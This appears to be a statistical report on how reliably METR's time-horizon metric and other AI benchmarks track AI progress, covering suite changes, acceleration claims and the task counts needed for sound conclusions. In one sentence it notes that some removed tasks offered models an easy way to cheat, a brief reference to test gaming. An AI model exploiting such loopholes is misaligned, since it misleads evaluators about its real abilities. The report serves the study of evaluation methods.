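METR's noise figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the apparent difference in difficulty between tasks of the same length comes from errors in measuring length. On the natural-log scale, the 4.7-fold spread is a standard deviation of 1.55, or a variance of 2.4. METR puts the standard deviation of the error at 0.78 for a single timing and 1.05 for an estimate. If 29% of tasks have estimated lengths and the rest average three timings each, the errors have a variance of about 0.46, roughly a fifth of the total. For tasks of eight hours or more, most of which have only estimated lengths, the share would be about 40%, assuming difficulty varies as much among long tasks as among short ones. More timings would reduce this part of the uncertainty, which may be large for the leading models, without any new tasks.

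Errors that push every task length in the same direction have a larger effect on the horizons, as in ErnestScribbler's 2.3-fold shift. One such error comes from averaging only successful attempts, as METR does. Someone who gives up after six hours would have needed longer than that to finish, so ignoring failures makes tasks look shorter than they are. Taking failed attempts into account raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, whereas METR's correction for random noise lowered them. The doubling time barely changed in any of these variants.

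### Exponential growth or something faster

A stable doubling time assumes exponential growth. Moss questioned this assumption by estimating task difficulties, model abilities and the trend over time in a single fit, instead of fitting a line through time horizons that had already been estimated. Ability could follow one of four paths. In the linear version, ability rises by the same amount each year, which makes the time horizon grow exponentially. Its growth speeds up in the quadratic version and can speed up or slow down in the power-law version, while in the saturating version ability levels off.

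All four versions fitted the results of models released up to December 2025 about equally well. The linear version gave a doubling time of 4.3 months (95% interval 3.7 to 5.1), close to METR's own estimate for the same period. But their forecasts differ. The table shows when the 50% horizon reaches one month of work and when it reaches 125 years under each version. Moss takes the 125-year milestone from the AI Futures group's forecast of an automated coder. The saturating version almost never reaches either milestone.

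| Path of ability | One month (95% interval) | 125 years (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |

The choice of path moves the central date by ten months for the one-month horizon and by two and a half years for the 125-year horizon. Moss warns that the intervals are too narrow, because the fit treats human times as exact.

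A METR researcher replied in the comments that the data go back to GPT-2 in 2019, and that the more unusual paths would probably fit the early years badly. When Moss added the older models, the four paths still fitted about equally well, but all of them fitted poorly around a bend in the data near the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024. Moss also tried a path on which ability becomes infinite at some date, but the data provided no information about when that would be.

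Later models have not resolved the question either. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5 and had a measured horizon of 12 hours, up from 5 hours 20 minutes. One doubling every 4.3 months would have given about 8 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, took the result as a sign that earlier forecasts had been much too conservative, and guessed that horizons would pass 100 hours by the end of 2026. However, the interval for Opus 4.6 is wide enough to be consistent with both the steady trend and a sharp acceleration.

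A further obstacle would remain even if evaluators tested more models on the same tasks. Moss assumes that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of task length. If difficulty instead rises more slowly beyond 30 hours, where the suite ends, models improving at a steady rate would have horizons that grow faster than exponentially. Nguyen and Fithian point out that nothing guarantees a straight line in that range. To distinguish faster AI progress from a slower rise in task difficulty, evaluators need tasks of those lengths with reliable human times.

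### What an 80% horizon means

Moss's more striking claim was that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long. This claim depends on what "80% success" means. The *typical* 80% horizon is the length at which a model has an 80% chance of completing a task of average difficulty for that length. The *marginal* 80% horizon is the length at which its average success rate over all tasks of that length is 80%. Success rates cannot exceed 100%, so hard tasks lower the average more than easy tasks raise it, which makes the marginal horizon shorter. The marginal horizon is also more useful to someone about to give an AI an unfamiliar task.

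For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss calculated a typical 80% horizon of 21 minutes and a marginal one of 0.8 minutes. METR had published a figure of about 15 minutes. Moss treated this as roughly a typical horizon, and therefore as a large overstatement.

METR staff objected that their method is closer to the marginal definition. METR fits its curve to every run on every task, so hard and easy tasks of the same length both affect it, and the variation between them makes the curve shallower. METR could not calculate a typical horizon, because its analysis does not estimate the average difficulty of tasks of a given length. Moss conceded that it was wrong to call METR's figure typical, but still doubted that it was marginal. The updated post kept the tenfold claim in its summary.

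METR's side has the better evidence. The success curves in Nguyen and Fithian's item-response version average over the spread of difficulties, as the marginal definition requires, and for the strongest models they nearly match a logistic curve. A statistician who works with METR also reported building a Bayesian version with the marginal definition. Its 80% horizons for recent leading models were about twice as *long* as METR's, although mostly within the uncertainty.

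The disagreement seems to come partly from the 26 long tasks and others whose lengths were only estimated. Moss counted errors in those estimates as real differences in difficulty, which makes results on a random task look less predictable. The statistician calculated horizons from timed tasks only. But even a 4.7-fold spread in difficulty cannot explain the gap between Moss's typical horizon of 21 minutes and marginal horizon of 0.8 minutes. If difficulty is normally distributed, four fifths of tasks are no more than 0.84 standard deviations harder than average. The marginal horizon should then be at most 4.7^0.84, or 3.7, times shorter than the typical one, but Moss's is 26 times shorter. The rest of the gap may arise because the fit also lets success on some tasks depend only weakly on a model's ability, so even a strong model has only a moderate chance on them.

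The 80% horizon is thus much less certain than the 50% horizon, and METR's published value could be too low. The dispute affects the trend less. Switching from the typical to the marginal definition makes Moss's linear forecast reach a one-month 80% horizon 20 months later, because it lowers all the horizons without changing how fast they grow.

### Errors that could tilt the trend

The next table compares the refits by their effects on horizons and on growth.

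| Change to the analysis | Effect on 50% horizons | Effect on growth |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible link between length and difficulty (Nguyen and Fithian) | Large for some models between 2 and 15 minutes, small for the strongest | Uneven between 2 and 30 minutes; growth in ability almost unchanged |
| Other success curves (METR) | Up to 35% lower for recent models | Slower at the recent end |
| Correction for random timing noise (METR) | 36% lower for Opus 4.6, little change before Opus 4.5 | Slower at the recent end |
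| Uncertainty in human times (ErnestScribbler) | Intervals 14% wider | Doubling time changes by less than 10% |
| Failed human attempts included (ErnestScribbler) | 28 to 47% higher | Doubling time changes by less than 10% |
| Trend and task difficulty fitted together (Moss) | None at 50% from the typical–marginal distinction | Doubling time of 4.3 months if growth is exponential, but its shape is uncertain |

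Errors matter for the trend when they affect long tasks, and therefore recent models, more than short ones. In March, METR corrected a fitting error of this kind. A penalty on steep slopes had lowered the horizons of weak models and raised those of strong ones, which made the trend look slightly too fast.

Random timing noise also inflates measured growth. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Opus 4.6 a year later, the measured horizon grew from one hour to 12, doubling about every 97 days. With the SIMEX figure of 7 hours 38 minutes for Opus 4.6, it would have doubled about every 118 days. Over the whole period since GPT-2, the same correction removes less than 5% of the growth. ErnestScribbler's finding that doubling times barely change therefore supports the long-run trend, but it should not be applied to the growth between two particular recent models.

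Failed attempts probably have little effect on the slope. Even if the range of 28 to 47% were entirely a difference between the oldest and newest models, it would add only a fifth of a doubling to the measured growth.

The choice of people could matter more. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled professionals, the recorded lengths of those tasks would be too short relative to those of the easier tasks. Recent models would then have longer horizons than METR reports, and the true trend would be faster. ErnestScribbler could not test this with the public data and asked METR for the information needed.

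One refit does change the growth rate substantially, because it measures a different quantity. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* (2026) compares models with the people who attempted METR's tasks. Those people also failed more often as tasks got longer. The paper defines a model's horizon as the longest task length at which the model is at least as reliable as they were. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, while the 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period.

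The difference can be explained by how the new horizon is defined, as the point where the success curves for AI and humans cross. If the two curves have similar slopes, a small shift in one moves the crossing point a long way. With logistic curves whose slopes stay constant, a human slope 72% as steep as the AI slope is enough to turn 6.8 months into 1.9. Errors grow in the same proportion, so an AI horizon uncertain by a factor of two would make the crossing point uncertain by a factor of about 12. This measure therefore depends even more heavily than METR's on which tasks are in the suite and who attempted them.

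## What happens to the trend when the tasks are changed

METR's bootstrap simulates a change of tasks by resampling the existing ones. METR also changed the actual tasks twice in 2026, replacing part of its suite in January and publishing results on much longer tasks in November. A model released in 2023 stays the same when the suite changes, so any change in its measured horizon comes from the test.

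### The January replacement

Version 1.0 of the suite had 170 tasks. For version 1.1, METR removed 15 of them, added 73 from its HCAST collection and revised 53 of the 155 it kept. Most of the removed or revised tasks had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or an easy way to cheat. METR also moved from its own testing software, Vivaria, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute.

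METR re-estimated horizons for 14 of the 33 models measured on version 1.0. Some of the others were no longer available, some would have needed a new scaffold, and some had been far from the frontier. The table gives 50% horizons for seven of the 14.

| Model | Version 1.0 (minutes) | Version 1.1 (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
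| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The seven models rank in the same order on both versions, but Opus 4.5's horizon was 91 times as long as the first GPT-4's on version 1.1, up from 54 times on the old suite. More growth over the same period means a shorter doubling time. Doubling times are shown here in days, with METR's 95% intervals where it gives them.

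| Models included | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 (162 to 223) | 197 |
| Since 2023 | 165 (129 to 211) | 131 (107 to 161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |
| The seven models above | 174 | 138 |

The first three rows are METR's own figures. METR used overlapping but not identical sets of models for the two versions, so the choice of models might have caused some of the difference. The last row comes from fitting a straight line to the same seven models on each version, which rules that out, and the doubling time still falls by a fifth.

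About three quarters of that fall comes from the two GPT-4 releases. The other five models alone give 122 days on version 1.0 and 118 on version 1.1. GPT-4's horizon of a few minutes is in the range where Nguyen and Fithian found that longer tasks are barely harder for AI, so a slightly lower pass rate there greatly shortens the horizon. The faster growth since 2023 therefore depends more on how version 1.1 measures old, weak models than on the long tasks METR added for the new ones.

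The near-identical figures since 2019 are weaker evidence of stability than they look. METR did not run GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new tasks, so the version 1.1 calculation reuses their old horizons, which strongly affect the slope.

### Tasks, software and chance

METR ran three models with every combination of old and new tasks and old and new software, so the effects of the two changes can be separated. The last column below gives the doubling time implied by the gap between GPT-4o (released in May 2024) and o3 (released in April 2025).

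| Tasks | Software | GPT-4o (minutes) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (minutes) | o3 (minutes) | Doubling time, GPT-4o to o3 (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 9.2 | 56 | 94 | 101 |
| Old | New | 6.0 | 59 | 78 | 91 |
| New | Old | 6 | 56 | 116 | 79 |
| New | New | 5 | 57 | 119 | 74 |

Changing the tasks shortens the doubling time by 17 to 22 days, while changing the software shortens it by 5 to 10 days. This agrees with METR's view that the software played a small part. But a doubling time estimated from two models is very noisy, and some of both differences may be due to chance variation between runs.

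The version 1.1 estimate of a 131-day doubling time since 2023 is just inside the version 1.0 interval. But METR points out that this interval describes the variation expected from an entirely new set of tasks, and the two suites share most of theirs. If tasks are independent and count equally, and the interval reflects only task sampling, the standard error of the difference between suites sharing 155 tasks is about 8%, or about 12% if the 53 revised tasks count as new. The actual change was two to three times as large as these standard errors, which is more than chance in the choice of tasks would usually produce.

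That calculation probably overstates the case against chance, because the long tasks, which matter most for recent models, changed more than the rest of the suite. METR still thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and says this naturally happens when a suite is updated without rigid selection criteria. If so, the trend changed partly because METR was measuring a slightly different quantity.

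### A faster estimate or faster progress

The online post *METR Time Horizons* presented the January update as showing that AI was progressing much faster. It contrasted METR's old doubling time of seven months, or growth of about 3.3 times a year, with a new rate of ten times a year. This comparison changes the time period as well as the tasks, because the seven-month figure covers the years since 2019 and the new rate covers a much shorter recent period.

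In METR's table, the doubling time on version 1.0 of the task suite is 196 days since 2019 and 109 days since 2024. On version 1.1, the doubling time since 2024 is 89 days. On a logarithmic scale, the choice of period accounts for about three quarters of the gap between 196 and 89 days, and the change of suite for the other quarter.

The acceleration depends less on the task suite than the growth rate does. Growth since 2024 was faster than growth since 2023 by a factor of 1.52 on version 1.0 and 1.48 on version 1.1. The suites share many tasks, so the second result only partly replicates the first. A few models from around the start of 2024 could also make the pace appear to change on both suites.

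METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), warning that horizons depend on the tasks used and putting the overall trend at one to four doublings a year. The estimates for the trend since 2023 work out at 2.2 doublings a year on version 1.0 and 2.8 on version 1.1. The estimated doubling time of 89 days for the trend since 2024 works out at 4.1 doublings a year, just above that range.

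### Longer tasks

By mid-2026 even METR's hardest tasks were too easy to set an upper limit on a frontier model's ability. In a preliminary evaluation before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 solved some that every public model METR had evaluated had failed. METR described the results as consistent with a roughly on-trend advance, but they would also be consistent with a larger one.

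In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported the next change of tasks, an update called TH2. It added tasks estimated to take humans far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, put the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about a working week and the doubling time at roughly 3.6 months.

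A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, which falls between version 1.1's estimates of 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Telling whether growth has sped up or slowed down would require comparing the same period. The result does suggest that growth did not collapse once METR added longer tasks. The new tasks could have shown a plateau if the old suite had been full of problems that happened to suit AI.

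The horizon of a working week, 40 hours, is harder to check and cannot be confirmed with the old suite, version 1.1, because it is longer than any task in it. The total growth from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra now depends on how METR links results from tasks that take a few minutes with results from tasks that take several days.

TH2 also included work that calls for judgement. In one exercise, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Earlier work by METR had found that AI agents perform substantially worse when a person assesses the whole result than when a program scores it.

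Adding many such tasks to the suite would shorten every model's horizon, but the effect on the trend would depend on how success on them changes over time. A task that every model fails provides almost no information about growth. The evaluation-design exercise shows a gap between AI and human researchers, but it cannot yet show whether that gap is closing at the pace of the software trend.

### Trends on other benchmarks

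TH2 and version 1.1 both come from METR, which has its own way of choosing tasks. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* applied the time-horizon method to nine existing benchmarks, most of them built by other groups.

On science questions, competition mathematics, competitive programming and METR's software tasks, the leading models had time horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more, doubling every two to six months. The doubling time on METR's tasks was in the middle of this group, at about four months since 2024. On WebArena and OSWorld, which test the use of websites and desktop computers, horizons were far shorter but grew at a similar rate. METR estimated that computer use lagged by about two years. Tesla's self-driving software, which METR had to measure by a different method, improved much more slowly, with a doubling time of about 20 months.

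METR warned that any one of these results is noisy. For several benchmarks it had only each model's overall score, which is not enough to estimate both the horizon and the slope β of the success curve, so it assumed a β of 0.6, the average on its own suite. Suppose every task in a benchmark takes people an hour and a model family's score rises from 50% to 75%. The horizon has doubled 1.8 times if β is 0.6 but only 0.9 times if β is 1.2, which makes the doubling time twice as long. METR found that assuming 0.6 made growth look too fast on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems whose true β is well above that.

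The task lengths were also often rough estimates. For a mock version of AIME, an American mathematics contest with 15 questions and a three-hour limit, METR assumed that the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest. The time horizon of a model that progresses from the easiest question to the hardest then doubles 2.3 times. If METR had assumed a ratio of 25, it would have doubled 4.6 times, and a doubling time of three months would have become six weeks. Some of the spread between benchmarks therefore reflects errors in estimating task lengths rather than differences in how quickly AI is improving at the tasks.

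*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* reported a doubling time of under three months on SWE-bench Verified, a bug-fixing benchmark, and took this as support for METR's trend because the tasks and human times came from outside METR. But the benchmark's task lengths are annotators' estimates of how long an engineer who knows the code would need, whereas METR mostly timed people who were new to the task. If familiarity saves a larger share of the time on short tasks than on long ones, growth on SWE-bench Verified will look too fast.

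WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, has given a doubling time of about five months, similar to METR's, but horizons almost four times as long. A factor of four is two doublings, so at that pace models would reach the same milestone about ten months earlier on WeirdML than on METR's tasks.

Some kinds of task have no meaningful time horizon. On Video-MME, which asks questions about videos, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 81.7% on clips under two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that decline to a score of 50% would give a horizon of over 1,000 minutes. METR left out benchmarks where length predicted success this weakly. On SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, METR found that a job's price did not significantly predict whether OpenAI's o1 could do it. Comparisons of doubling times therefore cover only work where longer tasks are clearly harder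 for AI.

### Why the spread is not a standard error

The benchmarks behind these nine doubling times are closer to a list of what researchers have found practical to test than to a random sample of the kinds of work people care about. The standard deviation of the doubling times, divided by three, is therefore not a valid estimate of the uncertainty in the general rate of AI progress.

Benchmark tasks are almost always easy to run and score, which also makes them easy to train on. METR thinks it plausible that other benchmark developers, like METR itself, favour subjects where models are close to making progress. METR also needed scores from many models, and few would be published for a benchmark on which models stayed at zero for five years. These kinds of selection favour fast growth, and they would remain if METR added 50 more benchmarks chosen in the same way.

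The benchmarks also overlap. Scores on two mathematics contests and a science quiz may all rise because of the same advance in reasoning, so together they are weaker evidence about AI in general than three independent results would be. Whole fields are also missing. METR notes that management and nursing are the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, and that the benchmarks mostly leave out the key skills of both.

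Records of real work inside companies provide a check that doesn't rely on benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared such data from OpenAI and Google with horizons extrapolated from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or a year and a half of progress at TH2's pace.

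Naam also argues that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolated trend predicts. Four months is too short to establish a different growth rate, particularly if the mix of work given to AI changed as employees learned to trust it. The difference in level is better supported, because it is large enough to remain even with considerable error from the uncertain 80% horizons and the conversion of the benchmark figures from another scale.

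### Claims of acceleration

To show that progress has sped up, an analyst has to estimate growth rates for two periods and find a difference between them that is large compared with the errors in both. Each period is shorter and includes fewer models than the whole trend, so its growth rate is much less certain.

The earlier example of ten models, two years and 50 tasks shows how severe this is. The average gain was 1.06 in log-odds a year, with a standard error of 0.27. Splitting the models into five older and five newer ones reduces S, the sum of squared dates, from 4.07 to 0.49 in each half. Some tasks are mastered faster than others, but these differences cancel if every model attempts the same tasks and the differences stay constant throughout. Even then, the difference between the two slopes has a standard error of 0.99, which is larger than the difference of 0.7 that would result if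 progress doubled from 0.7 to 1.4 a year. With 40 models the standard error would be 0.52, still too large to detect that change reliably.

*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) made an early claim of this kind in August 2025. It gave doubling times on METR's suite of about 210 days historically, 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025 so far, and concluded that progress was perhaps 50% faster than before. Five months later, METR changed its suite, which raised estimated growth since 2024 by 23% with no change to the models. An effect of that size is nearly half as large as a 50% acceleration, though too small to explain all of it.

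METR's strongest evidence for acceleration comes from inside Anthropic, where its staff worked from August to October 2026. They used AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, which tracks performance on tasks with checkable answers. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

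The interval excludes a constant rate, but it does not reflect uncertainty about METR's main method of analysis. Reasonable alternative methods gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and the low end would mean almost no acceleration. For well-specified tasks, METR judged the factor to be about two, but said that 1.3 or three would not surprise it.

The measured acceleration also depends on the estimate of earlier growth, because it is the ratio of recent growth to earlier growth. If Anthropic's earlier growth was 25% faster than the index shows, the acceleration falls from 1.9 to about 1.5. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR found an acceleration of only 1.4 when it included models from all developers. To explain the difference, METR suggested that the index may understate Anthropic's earlier progress, or that Anthropic may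 tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. It also acknowledged that overfitting to benchmarks could have inflated the estimate for Anthropic.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't settle these questions. They can still fit other trends to the published chart. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) found that a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before, also fits well. The two descriptions lead to different forecasts, because a jump from a larger model need not repeat every year. METR's analysis is evidence against a jump with no change in slope, so some acceleration on this index is likely, but its size is uncertain and it may not extend to less well-defined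 work.

### The missing unit of capability

Every claim about acceleration also assumes that equal steps on the scale represent equal improvements. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has this property. One degree Celsius is the same amount of warming at any starting temperature, but one more point on a benchmark might reflect a trivial improvement or a huge one. On Lewis's account, scores can usually rank models but cannot establish how much better one model is than another, and so cannot establish how fast AI is progressing.

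The seven models rank in the same order on both of METR's task suites, but the estimated doubling times differ by a fifth. Even a perfect ranking would not determine the rate of progress, because stretching parts of the scale can turn any steadily rising series into a straight line, an accelerating curve or a flattening one.

If a model family has horizons of one, two, four and eight hours in successive years, its yearly gain rises from one hour to two to four, but is constant when measured in doublings. The same results mean that growth in underlying ability is speeding up if each doubling is harder for AI to achieve than the one before, and slowing down if each is easier. The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found suggests that doublings are not all equally hard.

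Lewis's objection applies less to a time horizon than to a composite index, because people use hours of human work as a unit for other purposes. A manager who wants to know when AI can take on week-long programming jobs can use a doubling time for such jobs without believing that it measures general capability. The objection is much stronger against the idea that AI has a single growth rate, which METR's suite, SWE-bench and the Epoch index all measure imperfectly. Averaging their growth rates would not give a better estimate of that single rate unless there were a common unit to express it in.

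It also applies especially strongly to the 1.9-fold estimate. Anthropic's models covered the lower part of the index before October 2025 and the upper part afterwards, so the ratio compares growth on two different stretches of the scale. If a point is easier to gain near the top, steady progress will look like acceleration. Comparing how many months two developers each took to get from the same lower score to the same higher score avoids this problem, because stretching the scale doesn't change the dates. The comparison would still depend on which benchmarks went into the index.

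## How many tasks are enough

Once an evaluator has settled on a scale and a kind of task, they can use the variance components to work out how many tasks a claim needs. For the same kind of benchmark, some claims need a few dozen tasks, others need more than a thousand, and for some no number is enough. The requirement depends on whether the claim is about a whole ranking, the gap between two models, a growth rate or a change in that rate.

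### Ranking a pool of models

Solving the reliability formula for n gives the number of tasks needed to reach a target generalizability coefficient G, with one run per task:

n = [G/(1 − G)] · (σ²_MT + σ²_e)/σ²_M

In the invented leaderboard, the shares are 3% for agents, 15% for the interaction and 40% for the residual, so the second factor is (15 + 40)/3 = 55/3, or about 18.3. A target of 0.8 requires four times that many tasks, or about 73, and a target of 0.9 requires nine times as many, or 165. For score levels, 97 replaces the 55, as before.

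Hardy and colleagues point out that the coefficient equals the squared correlation between measured scores and universe scores. If both sets of scores are normally distributed, that correlation can also be used to calculate the chance that the benchmark ranks two randomly chosen agents correctly.

| Target coefficient | Chance of ordering a random pair correctly | Tasks for a ranking | Tasks for score levels |
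|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 75% | 18 | 32 |
| 0.80 | 85% | 73 | 129 |
| 0.90 | 90% | 165 | 291 |
| 0.95 | 93% | 348 | 614 |

These figures assume that the tasks are independent. If the tasks came in families like METR's, with a correlation of 0.5 within each family, a coefficient of 0.8 would take about 142 tasks instead of 73. If the agents' true share of the variance were 1% instead of 3%, it would take 220 independent tasks.

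### Telling two models apart

Readers of a leaderboard often want to know whether one particular model is better than another. Evan Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), on which *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* draws, brought the standard formulas for error bars and statistical power to language-model testing. Power is the chance that a test detects a difference that really exists. For two models that attempt the same tasks, with R runs per task, the usual calculation in this report's notation is

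n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · 2(σ²_MT + σ²_e/R)/δ²

Here δ is the true gap between the models. The 1.96 corresponds to a significance test at the 5% level and the 0.84 to a power of 80%. The next table uses the pooled HAL components, which are a model-by-task variance of 0.77 and a noise variance of 3.29 on the log-odds scale.

| True gap, near a 50% pass rate | Tasks with one run each | Tasks with six runs each |
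|---|---|---|
| 20 percentage points | 97 | 32 |
| 10 percentage points | 400 | 130 |
| 5 percentage points | 1,590 | 520 |

Detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many tasks. HAL's benchmarks have between 33 and 307 tasks, mostly with one run each, so none of them could reliably detect a five-point gap. The task counts in the six-run column may be too low, because HAL has too few repeated runs to show how much of the residual is luck.

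METR's suite averages about 14 tasks per doubling of task length. For a model in the middle of the range, with β at 0.6, tasks of all lengths together provide as much information as about 93 tasks that the model passes half the time. Allowing for related tasks reduces this to about 48. With six runs per task and the HAL components, this can reliably separate two models only if their time horizons differ by a factor of about two. The gap would have to be larger near the top of the suite, where tasks are scarcer.

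### More runs or more tasks

The error in one model's average score has a similar formula:

Var(score) = σ²_b/n + σ²_w/(nR)

The between-task variance σ²_b measures how much the model's chance of success differs from task to task, and σ²_w measures how much its results vary between runs of the same task. Running each task more times reduces only the error that comes from σ²_w.

*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* tested this on GAIA's 165 validation questions and on 50 questions from FRAMES, which requires a model to find facts in several documents and combine them. Most models made 64 attempts at each question. On GAIA's 86 medium-difficulty questions, GPT-5 with web search scored 54.2%, with a 95% interval from 44.9% to 63.5%. Treating the 5,504 attempts as independent would have given an interval of 1.3 points on either side, about seven times too narrow. On the 26 hardest questions,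 it scored 44.2%, give or take 16 points, even after 64 attempts at each.

If the total number of runs is fixed, the second term is fixed too, so it is best to spread the runs over as many tasks as possible. The paper compares two ways of using 400 runs. Four runs on each of 100 tasks give a standard error 68% lower than 40 runs on each of ten tasks. This assumes that σ²_b is five times σ²_w, a higher ratio than any of the paper's own results imply. But even with the lowest ratio the paper measured, for GPT-4o on the hardest GAIA questions, the standard error would still be 61% lower.

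Running each task more than once helps at most as much as running 1/ICC times as many tasks once each, where ICC is the intraclass correlation. That limit is 1.34 times as many tasks for GPT-5 on medium GAIA questions (ICC 0.745) and 3.3 times as many for GPT-4o on the hardest ones (ICC 0.304).

New tasks also cost more than new runs. If adding a task costs c times as much as one run, the number of runs per task that gives the smallest error for the money is

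R = √(c · σ²_w/σ²_b)

Suppose c is 100 after dividing the cost of writing a task among all the models that will attempt it. The best number of runs per task is about six for GPT-5 on medium questions and 15 for GPT-4o on the hardest, so METR's practice of six runs is reasonable for a fairly consistent model. When the aim is to compare models, differences in task difficulty cancel out, and the smaller interaction variance replaces σ²_b. With the HAL components, this raises the best number to about 21.

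The paper also finds that estimates of the intraclass correlation settle after 8 to 16 runs on structured tasks and 32 or more on complex reasoning. For GPT-4o on the hardest GAIA questions, the estimate fell from 0.428 with two runs to 0.341 with eight, 0.313 with 32 and 0.304 with 64. This does not mean that 32 runs are enough to measure a model's accuracy precisely, determine its rank or establish a trend.

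Much of this decline probably comes from the estimator. The paper measures σ²_b by the spread of the questions' average scores, and chance widens that spread when there are few runs. Stanford AIMS Lab recommends subtracting this kind of excess. Doing so would lower the eight-run estimate from 0.34 to about 0.28 and the 64-run estimate from 0.304 to 0.296, so evaluators who make the correction may need fewer runs than the paper suggests.

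### Estimating a growth rate

For a trend, the slope formula derived earlier can also be solved for n. If the target standard error is s,

n = (σ²_c + σ²_e/S)/(s² − σ²_u/S)

S is again the sum of squared release dates. The table uses the earlier assumed values of 0.8 for σ_c (the spread in how fast models master different tasks), 0.4 for σ_u (the scatter of models around the trend line) and 2 for σ_e (the residual), with an average gain of 1.06 log-odds a year. Each column heading gives the target standard error as a percentage of that gain.

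| Models | Years | 25% | 20% | 15% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 52 tasks | 290 tasks | impossible | impossible |
| 40 | 2 | 16 tasks | 28 tasks | 67 tasks | impossible |
| 10 | 6 | 11 tasks | 18 tasks | 36 tasks | 109 tasks |

With a standard error of 10%, the interval around a doubling time of 207 days would be about 173 to 257 days, compared with the earlier 140 to 410 days at 25%.

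Estimating a rough growth rate takes far fewer tasks than comparing two similar models, because the models at either end of the trend are so different. A gain of 1.06 log-odds a year for two years raises a pass rate from 26% to 74%, which even a crude test can detect. The six-year row is again too optimistic, because the oldest and newest models' results depend on different tasks.

In the impossible cases, the models' scatter around the line is enough to produce more error than the target allows. With ten models over two years, the standard error cannot fall below 19% of the slope, however many tasks the models attempt.

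Detecting an acceleration is harder still. Take the earlier example in which progress doubles from 0.7 to 1.4 log-odds a year, and suppose that the change comes halfway through the period. For an analyst to have an 80% chance of detecting it, the standard error of the difference between the two slopes has to be no more than 0.25. With 20 new models a year, the number of tasks required depends mainly on how long the analyst can wait:

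- after two years, no number of tasks is enough
- after three years, about 185 tasks are enough
- after four years, about 15 are enough.

These counts assume that the analyst knows when the change happened and that all tasks speed up equally. The tasks must also remain informative for four years, which 15 tasks are unlikely to do. Still, the example shows why enlarging a suite is a poor way to settle whether progress accelerated last year.

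### Where more tasks stop helping

Rankings have a similar limit when the claim is about models in general, not models in one particular scaffold. Hardy and colleagues prove that, as the number of tasks grows without end, reliability approaches

σ²_M/(σ²_M + σ²_MA/q)

As before, σ²_MA is the model-by-scaffold component and q is the number of scaffolds per model. If a model suits its scaffold especially well, it keeps that advantage on every new task, so averaging over tasks does not remove it.

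The next table starts from HAL's reported reliabilities, which correspond to q = 1, and shows how much unlimited tasks of the same kind would add to them. The last column, calculated from the published components, shows the effect of running every model in a second scaffold on the existing tasks.

| Benchmark | Tasks now | Reliability now | With unlimited tasks | With a second scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
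| Online-Mind2Web | 300 | 0.148 | 0.153 | 0.26 |
| GAIA | 165 | 0.318 | 0.325 | 0.48 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 | 0.543 | 0.552 | 0.70 |
| τ-bench Airline | 50 | 0.572 | 0.669 | 0.72 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | 0.841 | 0.892 | 0.91 |

The gain of 0.097 on τ-bench Airline, a customer-service test, is the largest on any of the nine benchmarks. On all nine, adding a second scaffold would help more than adding unlimited tasks. But even with unlimited tasks, reaching a reliability of 0.8 would take about nine scaffolds on GAIA and 23 on Online-Mind2Web. Those two estimates are very uncertain because they are based on only two scaffolds per benchmark.

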